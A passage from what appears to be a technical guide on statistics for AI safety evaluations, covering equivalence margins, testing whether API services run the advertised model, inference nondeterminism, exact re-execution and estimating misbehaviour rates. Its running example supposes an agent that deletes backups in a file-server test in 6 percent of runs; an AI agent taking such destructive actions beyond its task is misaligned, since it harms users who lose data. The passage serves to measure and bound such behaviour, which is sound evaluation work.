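An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as a margin m. The tester chooses m before seeing the data, as the largest difference that would not matter. The tester then runs two statistical tests, one to rule out a difference of +m or more and one to rule out −m or less, and claims equivalence only if both succeed. With each test at the 5 percent level, this means checking that the 90 percent confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference, lies entirely between −m and +m.

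The first statistical replication of the file-server test, where the deletion rate was 6 percent in the original 200 runs and 4.5 percent in the new 200, can serve as an example. Suppose the testers had chosen a margin of 2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.045 × 0.955/200) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points. The 90 percent interval is −1.5 ± 1.645 × 2.2, which runs from about −5.2 to +2.2 points. It contains zero, so the testers have not found a difference, but it extends beyond the margin at both ends, so they have not shown equivalence either. They simply have too few runs. If the true rate were 5 percent in both batches, an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence would require

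(1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 2,030

runs in each batch. Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

With a lot of data, a test can detect a difference that is too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, set a margin of 10 percentage points for treating a model's scores in the two languages as the same. All 12 models that scored above the floor met it, although four showed a detectable difference of up to 4.8 points on puzzles matched across the languages.

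Whether two results count as the same can depend on the margin of difference allowed. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared models with human respondents in an experiment on affordable housing. One model differed from the humans by 0.044 points on the scale of support, with a 90 percent interval from −0.058 to +0.139. The model passed with the preset margin of 0.20 and would have passed with 0.15, but not with 0.10. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that its data support instead of setting a pass mark. For the 400 file-server runs, that margin is about 5.2 points, almost as large as the deletion rate. This is more informative than "no significant difference", but someone still has to decide whether 5.2 points is acceptable.

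For safety claims, how close two results must be to count as the same should depend on the harm and on how common it is. A margin of 2 percentage points may be reasonable for a behaviour that occurs in 30 percent of runs, but if the behaviour occurs in 0.1 percent of runs, the same margin would let the rate rise about twentyfold. Many people who claim equivalence set no margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 public claims that a compressed model, one stored with fewer bits per weight, performs as well as the original. None included a numerical margin set in advance.

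### Testing whether two services run the same model

Safety results for a model hosted by one company apply to another company's service only if the two services behave alike, and a shared model name does not guarantee that. A provider may compress the weights or misconfigure the software without telling customers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a comparison of two distributions. An auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculates

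MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where y and y′ are answers from the trusted copy, z and z′ are answers from the service, and E is the average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. The function k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues mainly counted the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. If the service runs the same model, answers from the two sources are as similar to each other as answers from a single source, and the expected MMD is zero. The auditor rejects the service if the measured value is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

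In trials, this test detected known changes, such as compression and watermarking, at a median rate of 77.4 percent with an average of ten samples per prompt. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models. They accepted two numerical precisions and failed a service only if its outputs differed from the model's at both, which happened with eleven services. One service's outputs differed from those of the model it advertised about as much as that model's outputs differed from those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

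The choice of k determines what "the same model" means. If k records only whether answers are correct, the test compares accuracy and can miss other differences. For example, one service and a heavily compressed version of the same model both scored below 10 percent on a programming benchmark, though the service wrote plausible but incorrect code and the compressed version produced gibberish.

Providers can also make a switch harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test for such mixtures. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, adds that honest providers also differ because they choose their own temperatures, hidden instructions and penalties for repeated words, so "the same model" has to include a set of legitimate configurations. API-TAIL first finds the temperature that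 best fits a whole batch of answers, which accounts for most of these harmless differences. It then counts the answers that the advertised model would still be very unlikely to write. It sets its threshold by running the real model in 16 to 19 allowed configurations.

On 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. When a cheaper model answered 10 percent of 200 requests, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. The company also adapted the two earlier methods to the same set of allowed configurations and found that neither ever detected a 10 percent substitution on short answers, though their inventors might have adapted them better. With ordinary user settings, API-TAIL itself never detected a 10 percent substitution when the substitute was an older release of the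 same model served from the developer's own platform.

All three methods look for a difference, so a service that passes may still differ in ways the test was too weak to find. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends fixing the prompts and settings and comparing repeated samples with a reference copy before claiming that two providers serve the same weights. Even that comparison does not settle a safety question, because two services may produce similar text on the test prompts but behave differently on other tasks. Gao and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as prompts, and the continuations may look the same on two services that delete backups at different rates. To transfer a deletion rate from one service to another, a tester should run the deletion test on both and apply an equivalence margin to that rate.

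### Equal averages can hide different answers

Two models with the same average score may succeed on different questions. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The scores were exactly equal in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model missed 34 questions that the original got right and got 34 right that the original missed.

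Singh also compared two ways of compressing one model on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The average scores differed by only 0.58 points, but 17.66 percent of answers changed between right and wrong. An equivalence test needs more questions when two models disagree more often, because their average difference then varies more by chance. At this rate of disagreement, Singh calculates that a test with a margin of 2 points needs 2,730 questions for an 80 percent chance of success. But the formula assumes that the measured difference can stray too far in only one direction. If the two models are equally accurate, it can stray too far in either direction, so 2,730 questions give about a 60 percent chance, and reaching 80 percent takes about 3,780.

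A change from one wrong answer to another is even harder to see. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines diffusion language models, which refine a passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token. One question described a tall, intelligent boy with a scar and asked which trait he had most likely inherited. With 8-bit numbers the model chose the scar, and with 16-bit numbers it chose his intelligence. The expected answer was his height, so both answers scored zero.

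Some disagreement between runs is normal when a model samples its words at random. If it answers a question correctly with probability q, the chance that one of two independent attempts is right and the other wrong is 2q(1 − q), which is 50 percent when q is one half. A tester should therefore first measure how often the original model's answers differ between runs, and treat only disagreement above that rate as a sign of change.

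That extra disagreement matters for some claims and not for others. Suppose two services each delete the backups in 6 percent of runs across 100 different prompts. The first service deletes them in 6 percent of runs on every prompt. The second always deletes them on six prompts that mention a deadline and never on the other 94. A claim about the average rate is equally true of both services, but a customer who uses one of those six prompts on the second service will lose the backups every time.

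## Making a model run repeat exactly

Repeated runs of a model can fail to produce identical bits, the strictest standard of sameness, even at a temperature of 0, where the software draws nothing at random. In September 2025, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 requests to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

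### Why the rounding changes

A computer stores a floating-point number with a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Language models commonly use the bfloat16 format, which keeps eight binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. The next number it can store above 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 binary digits, both orders give the same sum for these three numbers, but order can still change the sum of other numbers.

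A model's token scores come from a great many long sums. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that usually do this work, perform many additions at once. Small programs called kernels divide each sum among the chip's processors, and the fastest way to divide it depends on how much other work there is. To keep the chip busy, a server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate the effect with two processors and a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone in its batch, each processor adds two of the numbers and the kernel combines the halves:

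(a + b) + (c + d)

If the batch contains four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds their numbers in order:

((a + b) + c) + d

A user can send the same request twice and get results that differ in their last digits, because those digits depend on how many other people are using the server.

The difference is usually harmless, but it can change the output when two tokens have almost equal scores. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) records a case where, at the 280th step of an answer, a score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest change bfloat16 can represent at that size. A different token then had the highest score, and the two texts diverged from there.

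To find out which tokens are vulnerable, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran test prompts 50 times alongside randomly chosen other prompts, using four models and four types of GPU. The scores shifted by similar amounts everywhere, but a token's probability changed noticeably only if it was between about 0.2 and 0.8. This follows from the formula for token probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a small shift δ in a token's score changes its probability p by about

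p(1 − p)δ

A shift of 0.125 therefore moves a probability of 0.5 by about 3 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.1.

Long answers are more likely to diverge because rounding has more chances to change a token. If each token changes with probability ε, at least one of n tokens changes with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 5,000, this probability is 2 percent for an answer of 100 tokens and 86 percent for one of 10,000.

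Even rare changes can matter for agents. Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 requests that required it to call a software function, and changing only the shape of the batch changed two of the calls. If each call independently had that chance of changing, an agent making 50 calls would have about a 41 percent chance of at least one change.

### How far the answers drift

Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, and two ordinary models. Each model answered the same questions at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups, one for each combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. In bfloat16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The length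 of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens in bfloat16, and both figures were zero in FP32.

The 9-point figure is partly due to the small test. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, although more than 90 percent of its answers diverged somewhere. FP32 reduced that share to 2.2 percent. The ordinary models varied less than the reasoning models, with standard deviations below 2 points on the competition problems. Some of that difference may come from answer length, because Yuan and colleagues limited the ordinary models to 2,048 tokens and allowed the reasoning models 32,768.

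Rounding matters much less for an average over many sampled runs. With 64 runs per competition problem at temperature 0.7, the same reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across six set-ups of 0.37 points in bfloat16 and 0.74 in FP32. Sampling alone could produce this much variation. If q is the chance of a right answer to a problem and q(1 − q) averages 0.1 over the 30 problems, the expected standard error is √(0.1/(64 × 30)), or 0.7 points. Yuan and colleagues recommend either many sampled runs with error bars or FP32 for a single run at temperature 0.

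FP32 roughly doubles memory use and computing time. Yuan and colleagues reduced that memory use by a third by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 for each calculation, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers then diverged. Extra digits make changed tokens rarer but don't eliminate them, because the order of addition still varies. No batch size is clearly safe, because Yuan and colleagues found more variation in token probabilities with small batches, while Fu and colleagues found more with large ones.

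### Repeatable arithmetic under changing conditions

Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation that models vary because GPU processors finish in a different order each time. That order does affect some kernels, which use atomic addition, where each processor adds its part to the total as soon as it is ready. But when the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got the same bits every time. The values in the first row of a product did change when the lab computed that row together with 2,047 other rows instead of by itself.

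In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested exact repetition on many models and rented NVIDIA GPUs. The tests used two standard software packages, unmodified and with no special repeatability settings turned on. Prompts were typically about 10,000 tokens long. The tests compared token probabilities, and in some cases the model's internal values, which can differ even when the text is the same. Repeated runs matched bit for bit as long as the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. Runs on two separate cards of the same GPU model also matched.

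Cankaya had reported early results from dozens of set-ups in a post, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*. In nearly all of them, results were identical within a fixed set-up, and the differences between set-ups were consistent rather than random. The later paper reports that the number of other requests in a batch could change a result, but their wording never did. For prompts above about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the prompt-reading stage but still affected the answer-writing stage.

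The experiments' results are consistent once we account for what each one held fixed. Cankaya found no variation when repeating each set-up unchanged, while Yuan and colleagues found a lot across 12 different set-ups. The 1,000 Feynman requests went to one server with one model, but the server's batches changed size with its load. So the arithmetic is mostly deterministic, and the variation comes from conditions that the user doesn't see or control.

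There are exceptions. Cankaya found that some kernels for integer-compressed weights use atomic addition, and that repeated runs with these kernels differed. Qi and colleagues found that the default attention kernel on NVIDIA's H100 gave different texts even when the prompt was alone in its batch, and that the differences disappeared when they switched the kernel off. Older systems had similar problems. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme studied image-processing networks on 75 platforms and found that results sometimes varied on a single platform. A tester therefore has to check each set-up by running it at least twice.

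### Making the batch irrelevant

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to use kernels that always add in the same order. Let F_n be a kernel applied to a batch of n requests, and let x_i be the request in position i of batch X. The kernel is batch-invariant if

F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j whenever x_i = x′_j

Batch-invariant kernels give a request the same result in any position of any batch of any size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

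Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't divide the work in whatever way is fastest for each batch. Thinking Machines Lab timed an 8-billion-parameter model generating 1,000 short answers, which took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent with better-optimized kernels. In its tests of 50 trials each, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one in each test.

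Larger models can slow down more. Zhao and colleagues, who tested models including DeepSeek-V3, found that batch-invariant kernels reduced the number of tokens a server could produce per second by up to 74 percent. The slowdown can also affect users who don't need repeatable answers. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), the output of a server handling 11 requests at once fell by 56 percent when just one of them required a deterministic answer.

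Newer methods keep the fast kernels and fix the shape of the batch instead. CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt separately, then pads the batch to a constant size with dummy entries. One generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. BlockLock, from Qi and colleagues, lets prompts share a batch but gives the protected request the same shape and position every time. In one software package, it took less than 1 percent longer than ordinary batching. Qi and colleagues found that their own version of CoRun took more than three times as long as ordinary batching. Each team designed its own comparison, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain.

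None of these methods guarantees the same bits on a different type of GPU. Most also require the same number of GPUs, because dividing a model among more GPUs changes the order of addition and therefore the sums. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) removes that restriction by fixing the order of addition across GPUs as well as within them.

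### What the main engines support

An inference engine is the program that loads a model and answers requests. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source engines, both offer a deterministic mode, but a tester has to switch it on.

vLLM's *Reproducibility* warns that the engine does not guarantee repeatable results by default, for the sake of performance. For a fixed set of prompts processed offline, a tester can make the batching itself predictable by turning off multiprocessing. A live server needs batch-invariant kernels. An earlier version of the vLLM documentation offered no solution for live servers, because it was "almost impossible" to control how requests arrive and form batches. The new kernels avoid that problem by making the batches irrelevant. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta. It works on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware,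 and the list of tested models runs from very small ones to DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both the hardware and the version of vLLM have to stay the same.

SGLang has a similar option, `--enable-deterministic-inference`, and includes a test that counts distinct outputs. The option also works at temperatures above 0, where each request can have its own sampling seed. But according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, every request without a seed gets seed 42 in this mode, which could ruin an estimate of a rate. A tester who sends the file-server prompt 200 times without setting seeds, and returns the same tool outputs each time, will get 200 identical runs.

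### A procedure for exact re-execution

Most of the work comes before the original run. If that run used ordinary kernels, a tester cannot reproduce it by switching to batch-invariant kernels later, because the new kernels add numbers in a different order. The following steps would make run 83 of the file-server test repeatable.

1. Keep a copy of the weights in the exact format that ran, including any compression, and a cryptographic hash of the file to prove that nobody has changed it.
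2. Save the whole software stack, including the engine, the numerical libraries and the scaffold. Cankaya found that one minor update to NVIDIA's CUDA software changed nothing on an A100 GPU, but a move from version 11.8 to 12.1 shifted a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent.
3. Record the GPU model, the number of GPUs and the way they divide the work. The reading and writing stages may divide it differently.
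4. Record the number format. In Cankaya's tests, changes to precision and compression altered results more than changes of hardware or batch size did.
5. Use batch-invariant kernels or a fixed batch shape. Otherwise, record the batch size at every step, which is one whole number each time. If the server mixes reading and writing in one batch, record the stage and length of every request in it too.
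6. Give each request its own sampling seed, and save the temperature and any rule for cutting off unlikely tokens.
7. Save the full input as tokens, including hidden instructions and anything the scaffold inserts, such as the date.
8. Record every tool output and return the recording during the repetition, or restore the server to a saved state and run the commands again.
9. Run it twice and compare the tokens and their probabilities. Probabilities can reveal a difference in the set-up before it changes a token.

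The eighth step is the hardest for an agent. Recorded outputs work only while the agent issues the same commands. If it asks for a file that the original run never opened, the testers have no recording to return. A saved copy of the server can answer new commands, but its clock, process numbers and network delays may still differ. Timing matters especially in the disk-space test because the agent has only ten minutes. A deterministic mode that runs a third slower would leave the agent less time at every turn, and an agent that checks the clock would read different times. The testers should return the recorded times, or set the limit in tokens instead of minutes.

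### Where exact repetition is impossible

Customers of a closed service cannot carry out most of this procedure, because the provider controls the weights, hardware, software and batches. The provider may be able to rerun an incident exactly if it keeps the necessary records, but outsiders then have to trust that rerun or settle for comparing rates.

Model retirement is a harder limit, because once a developer withdraws a closed model, outsiders can read old transcripts but can't produce new runs. If the developer deletes the weights, nobody can run the model again. The live internet is just as difficult to restore. A recording of an agent's browsing contains only the pages it opened, as they were at that moment, and not what it would have found by following another link or filling in a form differently.

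The need for old hardware may be less of an obstacle, because Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. So far it has reproduced only one small model, with 4 billion parameters. In a test of one of that model's attention blocks with 4,000 tokens, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values it checked. It does not yet support mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. Most leading models use this design.

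Training runs are harder to repeat because they also include a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. Cankaya notes that its kernels use atomic addition more often, although deterministic alternatives exist. According to Thinking Machines Lab, one common version of the backward attention kernel avoids atomic addition but needs 40 percent more arithmetic. Exact repetition is possible at least on a small scale. LMSYS and its partners ran reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, twice on an 8-billion-parameter model and got identical training curves. They had to replace the attention kernel and fix settings in several other programs. Such a rerun can show that a developer's account of the training is accurate, but supporting a claim about the training method still requires models trained with new seeds.

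### What exactness is good for

vLLM, SGLang and LMSYS all recommend their deterministic modes for debugging. A programmer can return to the moment just before a failure as often as necessary. Incident investigators can use exact reruns in the same way to locate a fault, and also to check whether a record is genuine.

When a run repeats exactly, testers can also change one thing and know that any difference in the output comes from that change. They still need many runs with different seeds to find out whether the change makes deletions more common.

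Exact repetition is most useful when a change should have no effect. Suppose the developer adds a logging tool to the file-server agent and wants to know whether the earlier safety results still apply. The developer reruns the 200 original runs with their original seeds, and all 200 transcripts match. The deletion rates with and without the tool can differ by no more than the share of runs in which the tool changes the transcript. With no changes in 200 randomly seeded runs, that share is below 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Comparing two independent batches would take about 2,000 runs in each to establish a margin of 2 percentage points, as calculated earlier. If some transcripts differ, the developer has to find out why, but a difference does not prove harm, because the agent may only be rounding its sums differently, as the climate modellers' new machine did.

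Repeated runs with the same seed count as only one sample, as with the developer's 100 identical transcripts, and even whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend on the seed. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't help. If the set-up repeats exactly, an agent that deletes the backups in 6 percent of sampled runs will either always or never delete them at temperature 0.

A tester also cannot use accidental rounding differences as a substitute for random draws. Of the 1,000 answers, 992 had "Queens" and eight had "New York City". The competing tokens must have had nearly equal scores for rounding to reverse them, so at a temperature of 1 the model would have chosen each about equally often, rather than choosing the second 0.8 percent of the time. The observed split reflects the batches on that server at that moment.

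## Repeating runs to estimate how often a behaviour occurs

To estimate a rate, a tester gives each run its own sampling seed and a freshly restored server, then counts the bad runs. Saying which runs the rate describes and how far the true rate could be from the observed one is harder than counting them.

### From a count to an interval

The first step is to define what counts as a run and which model version, scaffold, temperature and scenarios the claim covers. Suppose the file-server testers start 210 runs, ten of them crash, and the agent deletes the backups in 12 of the other 200. Leaving out the crashes gives a rate of 6 percent. But if the testers can't tell what the agent would have done in the crashed runs, the rate for all 210 could be anything from 5.7 to 10.5 percent. The rate also depends on the unit it is measured over. At 6 percent per run, a customer who uses the agent once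 a day has an 84 percent chance of losing the backups at least once in 30 days, if the runs are independent.

The testers then count the deletions and report an interval of plausible true rates. For yes-or-no outcomes, a good choice is the interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The interval contains every rate p that lies within z standard errors of p̂, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 12 deletions in 200 runs, the interval is 3.5 to 10.2 percent. If the testers repeated the whole test many times, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate.

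A simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), uses the standard error at the observed rate and gives 2.7 to 9.3 percent. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried it on simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. When a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly.

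Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian interval both performed well in the same simulations. The Bayesian method first treats all rates as equally likely. After x events in n runs, its distribution for the rate is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), and the interval is the middle 95 percent of that distribution. For the file server, the Bayesian limits are almost identical to Wilson's.

Neither interval allows for mistakes by the grader. If the grader catches a share s of real deletions and wrongly flags a share f of harmless runs, then

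true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

If the observed rate is 6 percent, s is 90 percent and f is 2 percent, the true rate is about 4.5 percent. This correction matters little when a program checks whether a folder exists, but it may matter when a language model reads transcripts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating statistics directly from a model's verdicts, which it describes as common practice. A tester can estimate s and f by having people check a random sample of the verdicts, but the uncertainty in those estimates widens the interval.

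### What a clean record rules out

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. This is why 200 matching transcripts could bound the effect of the new logging tool at 1.5 percent.

A tester needs about 30,000 runs without the behaviour to put an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on its rate. That limit still allows about 100 occurrences in a million uses, though the actual number may be lower. Reducing the limit to one expected occurrence in a million uses would take about 3 million runs without the behaviour.

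A tester should also plan for the possibility that an agent meets the target but fails the test by chance. Suppose the agent's real rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the target rate. It still has a 63 percent chance of at least one deletion in 30,000 runs. One deletion raises the upper limit to about 1.6 in 10,000, which is above the target. A test that allows for one deletion needs about 47,000 runs to show that the rate is below the target. The tester has to choose between the shorter and longer tests beforehand, because extending the test only after a failure gives the model a second chance to pass.

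### Runs of one scenario and runs of many

Thirty thousand clean runs of the disk-space test bound the deletion rate in that test. They don't bound the rate when the agent is migrating a database or tidying a shared drive, because those runs all repeat one scenario. A claim about a range of tasks needs a sample of scenarios (how to choose them is a matter for alignment assessment). With m scenarios and k runs of each, the variance of the average rate is

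σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mk)

where σ_b² is the variance of the true rates between scenarios and σ_w² is the average variance of a single run's outcome within a scenario. It is the same formula as for several trained models, with scenarios in place of models. More runs per scenario shrink only the second term.

Suppose the agent misbehaves in 30 percent of runs on average, the between-scenario variance is 0.09 and the within-scenario variance is 0.12.

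| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error (points) | Standard error if all runs were independent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Running the same 50 scenarios ten times as often improves the estimate by only 0.2 points, while doubling the number of scenarios improves it by 1.3. A tester who treated the 5,000 runs as independent would report an error about one-seventh of the real one. The simplest way to avoid this is to average the runs within each scenario, then divide the standard deviation of those averages by √m, where m is the number of scenarios. The result includes the variance between scenarios and the variance between runs of the same scenario.

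If scenarios cost nothing to write and check, it would be best to run 500 of them once each. If a new scenario costs C times as much as a run, the most efficient number of runs per scenario is √(C × σ_w²/σ_b²), where σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same scenario and σ_b² is the variance between scenarios. When a scenario costs as much as 20 runs, that is about five. If the claim covers only the 50 scenarios in the test, σ_b² does not contribute to the standard error, which is 1.5 points for 500 runs.

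Statisticians already know these methods, but AI developers seldom published error bars until recently. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, set out the between-and-within formula for readers used to marking the highest score in bold. Miller also showed how much grouping can matter. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, adjusting for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

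Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions. At temperature 0, the model is always right on the questions where that chance was above one half and always wrong on the rest. This removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating runs cannot reduce the variance between questions.

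Scenarios can also share a source, for example when a tester asks a language model to write ten variations on each of ten stories. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of shared sources using school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

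The textbook correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where V is the number of problems per source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates. With ten problems per template, the variance is 7.7 times larger, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the typical ρ was about 0.03. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Safety testers can't assume either value for their own scenarios, but Qiu's method lets them estimate ρ from a pilot or from earlier models' results.

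### Averages and individual requests

An average rate can be precise even when a model's response to the same request changes from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures, using a different sampling seed each time, and another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen counted a request as a flip if its five answers at one temperature did not all have the same label. The average flip rate across the four models was 7.8 percent at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1.

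The flips at temperature 0 come partly from the rounding differences between batches, since Larsen used vLLM without its deterministic settings. Qwen 2.5, one of the four models, gave five identical texts for only 17.6 percent of requests. The grader also added noise, giving different labels to identical answers in at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. Many other flips were between refusal and partial compliance. The flip rate over all 20 answers per request fell from 24.9 percent to 11.4 percent when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

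A flip rate also depends on the number of seeds. A model that complies with a request 6 percent of the time will flip in 27 percent of sets of five answers and in 71 percent of sets of 20. Studies with different numbers of seeds can therefore be compared by compliance rate but not by flip rate.

Larsen concludes that testing each request once is unreliable and recommends at least three samples per request, enough for about 95 percent agreement with the majority label. This is right for a claim about an individual request, but not for an average. By the variance formula, one answer to each of 876 requests gives a better estimate of the average than three answers to each of 292. The majority label is also a strange target for safety work, because a model that gives harmful instructions in two answers out of five would count as refusing.

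The opposite approach gives credit only when every attempt succeeds. This stricter score suits an agent that handles the same folder of backups every night, because one failure is enough to lose them.

Some tests count a question as correct only if the model gets it right on every try. The score then falls with repetition if the model fails different questions each time. Suppose a model answers 97 percent of questions correctly on a single try. If it always failed the same 3 percent, it would still score 97 percent however many times it repeated the test. If it instead had a 97 percent chance of answering each question correctly on each try, it would get five tries in a row right only 86 percent of the time. A large fall therefore shows that the model makes many of its mistakes on only some tries.

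### Learning more from few runs

Runs of agents can be expensive, so testers often have only a handful per scenario. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical framework that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published for this problem. The framework treats the scenarios' rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution and the individual rates together. This approach, called partial pooling, moves each scenario's estimate part of the way towards the overall average, and further when the scenario has few runs.

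In a simplified version, the weight on a scenario's own result is σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²/k). With the variances in the table, this weight is 0.6 for two runs and 0.88 for ten. A scenario with no misbehaviour in two runs gets an estimated rate of 12 percent, because two runs are little evidence and the average is 30 percent. With no misbehaviour in ten runs, the estimate is 3.5 percent.

Luettgau and colleagues also object to comparing a single number with a threshold, since a score of 24.9 percent is no more reassuring than 25.1 if the limit is 25. Their approach can give the probability that the true rate exceeds the limit. For the file-server agent, with 12 deletions in 200 runs, the probability that the true rate is above 5 percent is 79 percent under the Beta distribution. A company with a 5 percent limit would then have to decide how high a probability of exceeding it to accept.

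These models have to fit the data. The US standards agency, NIST, compared a related class of models with simpler methods in its report AI 800-3. The models gave similar average scores and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently, provided the analyst had specified them well. Partial pooling is particularly risky in safety testing because, if one scenario really is much worse than the others, some of its bad results may be attributed to chance, which pulls the estimate down. Testers should publish the raw count for each scenario next to the pooled estimate.

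### When to stop

Testers can also save money by stopping once they know enough, but the stopping rule affects what the result means. Suppose a developer runs the disk-space test in batches of 50 and stops at the first batch with no deletions. At a deletion rate of 6 percent, each batch has only a 4.5 percent chance of being clean. But the developer has a 60 percent chance of getting a clean batch within 20 tries, so reporting only that batch would be badly misleading.

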